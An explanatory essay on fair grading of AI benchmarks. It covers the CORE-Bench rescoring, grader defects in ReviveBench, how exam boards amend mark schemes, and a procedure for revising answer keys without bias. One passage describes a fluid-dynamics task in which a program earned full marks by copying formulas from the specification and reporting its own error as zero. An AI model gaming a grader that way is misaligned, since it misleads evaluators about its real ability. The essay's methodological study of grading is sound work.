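Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. Each model scores 72%, with 280 answers marked wrong, 80 of which are correct. If someone reviews only A's failures and marks those 80 answers correct, A rises to 80% and B stays at 72%. A now leads by 8 percentage points, even though every correction was justified and the two models are equally accurate.

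Adding A's 80 answers to the key and rescoring both models helps, but B gains only where it wrote its answers in the same form as A. The table is based on the assumption that this is true of half of B's rejected answers.

| What the evaluator does | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original key | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reviews A's failures and corrects only A's score | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Reviews A's failures and rescores both models | 0.80 | 0.76 |
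| Reviews both models' failures and rescores both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Reviewing only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it, because the review doesn't check wrong answers that the grader accepted. It can also add errors. A reviewer who mistakenly accepts 5% of A's 200 wrong answers gives A another point.

### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

In CORE-Bench, AI agents rerun the code of published papers and answer questions about the results. The benchmark's hardest level has 45 tasks. Several of its makers also run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares models using standard agent programs, the software that lets a model run commands and read files. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with HAL's own program, CORE-Agent.

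About a week later, Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that the model did much better in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, and that some of its remaining failures were grading errors. Kapoor (2025) reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the model scored 78% with Claude Code under the same automatic grader. The team then checked the model's responses by hand, marked eight more tasks correct and removed one task whose data had disappeared from the web, which raised the score to 95%.

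HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives the final figure as 95.5%, which fits 42 correct out of the 44 remaining tasks. (The automatic grader had passed 35 tasks, and eight more make 43, so the published counts agree only if the removed task had originally passed.)

Some of the grading errors came from the tolerances. The benchmark's makers had run each paper's code three times and used the kind of interval described earlier, whose width depends on how much the runs vary. If all three runs give exactly the same number, the interval shrinks to that value. An agent then fails if its computer rounds slightly differently and it gets 0.8731000001 instead of 0.8731. Other tasks were vague enough to have several valid answers.

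In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repaired the answer key by widening every interval by the default tolerance of a standard numerical library, about one part in 100,000 for most numbers. They also accepted unrounded answers where the key had a rounded one, and listed several answers for some questions. One question asked for the colour of a line that appeared in two plots in different colours, so the new key accepts both.

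Three identical runs don't prove that a program always gives the same result. On one task, several agents failed without any visible mistake, so Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. If a program gives a different answer one time in five, three runs will fail to show it about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$).

When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and many got stuck installing software. Few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form, so these faults went unnoticed until a strong agent attempted the benchmark.

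### Separating the agent program from the grading

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code added 36 points under an unchanged grader, and correcting the grading added about 18 more, so only part of the rise from 42% to 95% is due to Claude Code.

Of the 49 entries on the leaderboard, only Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has a manually validated score. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5, also run with Claude Code, is 16 points on the automatic scores, but 33 points if a reader compares its validated 95.5% with Sonnet's automatic 62.2%. Some of Sonnet's 17 failures may also have been grading errors.

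This doesn't undermine the team's main claim, that an agent had solved nearly all of CORE-Bench, because that claim concerns one system. HAL still shows the automatic score, with the validated one in brackets. A claim about how far Opus 4.5 leads the other systems would need the same review for all of them.

Nadgir and colleagues later ran 20 combinations of model and agent program on a corrected version of the benchmark, all graded by one script.

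| System | Original automatic score | After manual regrading | Corrected benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 with Claude Code | 77.8% | 95.5% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent | 42.2% | not published | 82.1% |

The gap between the two programs fell from 36 points to 8, or three tasks out of 39, which is well within the margin of error. These were new runs on a different set of tasks, so the drop doesn't show that unfair grading had caused most of the original gap. CORE-Agent also had five hours per task while Claude Code had 45 minutes, and five of Claude Code's seven failures with two Opus models were timeouts. The agent program can still make a large difference, since GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex program and 51.3% in CORE-Agent.

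This second review also examined answers that the grader had accepted. It found 20 original tasks that agents could answer correctly without reproducing the paper, all of which a review of failures alone would have missed. For example, an agent could guess the label of a blue line from the plotting software's usual order of colours.

### Twenty-eight grader defects

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, recorded every fault they found in their own graders. In their benchmark, ReviveBench, agents repair old software that no longer runs or build new software from a specification. It has 23 tasks, and a program that the agent can't see grades each one.

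They found 28 defects, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. Evaluators therefore have good reason to check the grader before attributing a surprising failure to a weakness in the model.

The 28 faults don't give a false rejection rate, because one fault might affect a single answer or every answer to a task. False acceptances are harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to check a passing score. One of the two false-acceptance faults was serious. In a fluid-dynamics task, a 134-line program could get full marks by copying formulas from the specification and reporting its own error as zero. Liu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier claim that the task showed real ability to solve such problems.

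Several false rejections were found by looking for models that agreed with each other but disagreed with the reference answer. In one case, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures, but the reference answer included a scale factor missing from the specification. In another, Opus 5 scored 29 out of 31 at all five reasoning-effort settings. Grader defects caused both lost points, and after the repair it scored 31 at every setting.

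Agreement among models on an answer that differs from the key is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the key is wrong. Four models once agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that produced the reference had repaired a shape whose edges crossed before measuring its area, while the grading code had not. Models can also share a mistake, so an evaluator who changed the key by majority vote would sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

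### How exam boards handle unlisted answers

Exam boards in England expect their answer keys, which they call mark schemes, to be incomplete. According to Ofqual's *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014), senior examiners meet before the main marking starts. They mark real scripts from across the full range of performance, then finalise the mark scheme in light of what students wrote. The meeting takes one day for marking on paper and two or three days for marking on screen.

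AQA calls its *A-level Chemistry 7405/1 Paper 1 Inorganic and Physical Chemistry Mark scheme* (2025) "a working document". Every examiner studies some scripts, and together they discuss and rule on alternative answers that the scheme doesn't cover. An examiner who later meets another unusual answer must refer it to the lead examiner.

Examiners don't know whose work they are marking. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that most boards also check that examiners stay accurate by mixing answers with agreed marks into on-screen marking. An evaluator can do the same with human reviewers or a language model.

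Changing the answer key late can still leave earlier answers wrongly scored. In Tes' *Pupils could be given 'wrong' marks for Sats*, a marker of national tests for primary schools describes receiving new instructions by email four days after marking began. They showed that some of her marks were wrong, but the computer system did not let her reopen the ones she had submitted. An evaluator who has kept every response can avoid this problem by rerunning the grader with the new key.

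Evaluators can copy the sample-script meeting by collecting responses from several models, deciding which unlisted answers to accept, and finalizing the key before anyone calculates a score. Unlisted answers found later need a procedure like the one below.

### A procedure for amending the key

1. **Pool the disputed answers from all models.** If there are too many rejected answers to read, draw the same number at random from each model. Add a random sample of accepted answers. Group identical answers to the same question, so that each gets one ruling whoever wrote it.
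2. **Hide the model's name.** Reviewers should see the question and the extracted answer, and the full response only if they need it, because a model's style can give it away.
3. **Decide by a written rule.** Reviewers record the reason for each ruling in words that also cover similar answers to other questions.
4. **Issue a new version of the key.** Its log lists every form added or removed, with the reason and the date.
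5. **Rescore every model.** This includes models that lose points.
6. **Publish the old and new scores side by side.**

Suppose a model says that Thomas Jefferson Snodgrass wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. Samuel Clemens, the novel's author, signed some comic letters with that name in the 1850s. The key already lists "Josh", another of his early pen names, as unacceptable. The reviewers might write the rule "accept a pen name if it identifies the author by itself". Under this rule, Snodgrass is acceptable and Josh still isn't. The rule also applies to every other question about an author, but both names remain wrong answers to the question that asks for the author's real name.

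Rescoring works only if the question has stayed the same. When Liu and colleagues repair a grader, they rescore the models' stored work, but they run the models again if the repair adds information to the specification, because a model might have answered a clearer question differently.

A new grader can also introduce faults. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu (2026) regraded stored conversations from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An announced correction to the banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. But when Liu regraded four files of telecom tasks, the software misread their type and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error. The evaluator should therefore rerun the grader's tests for every new version and read a sample of the changed verdicts, including those that went from right to wrong.

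Publishing a model's scores on both the old and corrected versions of a test helps readers separate progress in models from changes in grading. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version of a test of office tasks and 57% on the corrected one. A newer model that scores 57% on the corrected version has only matched GPT-4, but it would seem 8 points ahead if compared with GPT-4's old score.

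Changing the answer key often affects scores more than rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected the labels of a difficult image-recognition test, and the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5% under one scoring method. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order) on one sample. Under a stricter scoring method, models near the top moved by up to two places.

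### Whether the new key fits only the models already seen

When an evaluator amends the key using responses from ten models, it contains the unusual forms those models used. An eleventh model that writes its answers differently is then at a disadvantage, like model B in the third row of the earlier table, which scores 0.76 instead of 0.80. This disadvantage may grow as the evaluator reviews the original ten models more thoroughly.

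Researchers who test search engines have studied a similar problem for decades. They can't judge every document in a large collection, so they pool the documents the participating systems return, judge those, and treat the rest as irrelevant. A later system that finds a relevant document outside the pool gets no credit for it.

*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured this bias by removing the documents that only one family of systems had found, then repeating the test for each of six families. This reversed the order of 10 pairs of systems on one dataset, eight on another, one on a third and none on a fourth. Judging the new documents whenever a system joined corrected all 19 reversals.

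*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) found that a collection from the eighth Text Retrieval Conference, in 1999, could still be used to score new neural systems fairly. However, it warns that the usual checks can miss problems because they rely on the systems available when a collection was built. Answer keys may also age faster than document pools, because a collection holds a fixed number of documents, while an answer can be worded in unlimited ways.

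To measure the bias in an answer key, an evaluator can leave out all the models from one developer, amend the key using the others' answers, and score the omitted models. The evaluator then adds the omitted models' disputed answers to the review and scores those models again. If their scores rise from 0.76 to 0.80, a new developer's models could start about 4 percentage points behind. If the scores rise by only 0.2 percentage points, the key probably works well enough for such models.

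Some changes to the answer key apply more widely than others. CORE-Bench's wider intervals help any future agent whose computer rounds differently, while accepting a second line colour helps only with one question. Evaluators should prefer a general rule where they can use one without accepting wrong answers, and add single answer forms where no rule fits.

Even a good rule won't cover every case, so each new model's rejected answers need the same blind review before the model gets a final place in the ranking. Until then, the evaluator should mark its score as provisional. If the review changes the key, the older models need rescoring too, which takes little effort when the grader is a program and the responses are on file. Most of the effort goes into the review. An evaluator who doesn't have time to review a new model fully can label a random sample of its responses and publish the sample's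 false rejection rate beside the score.
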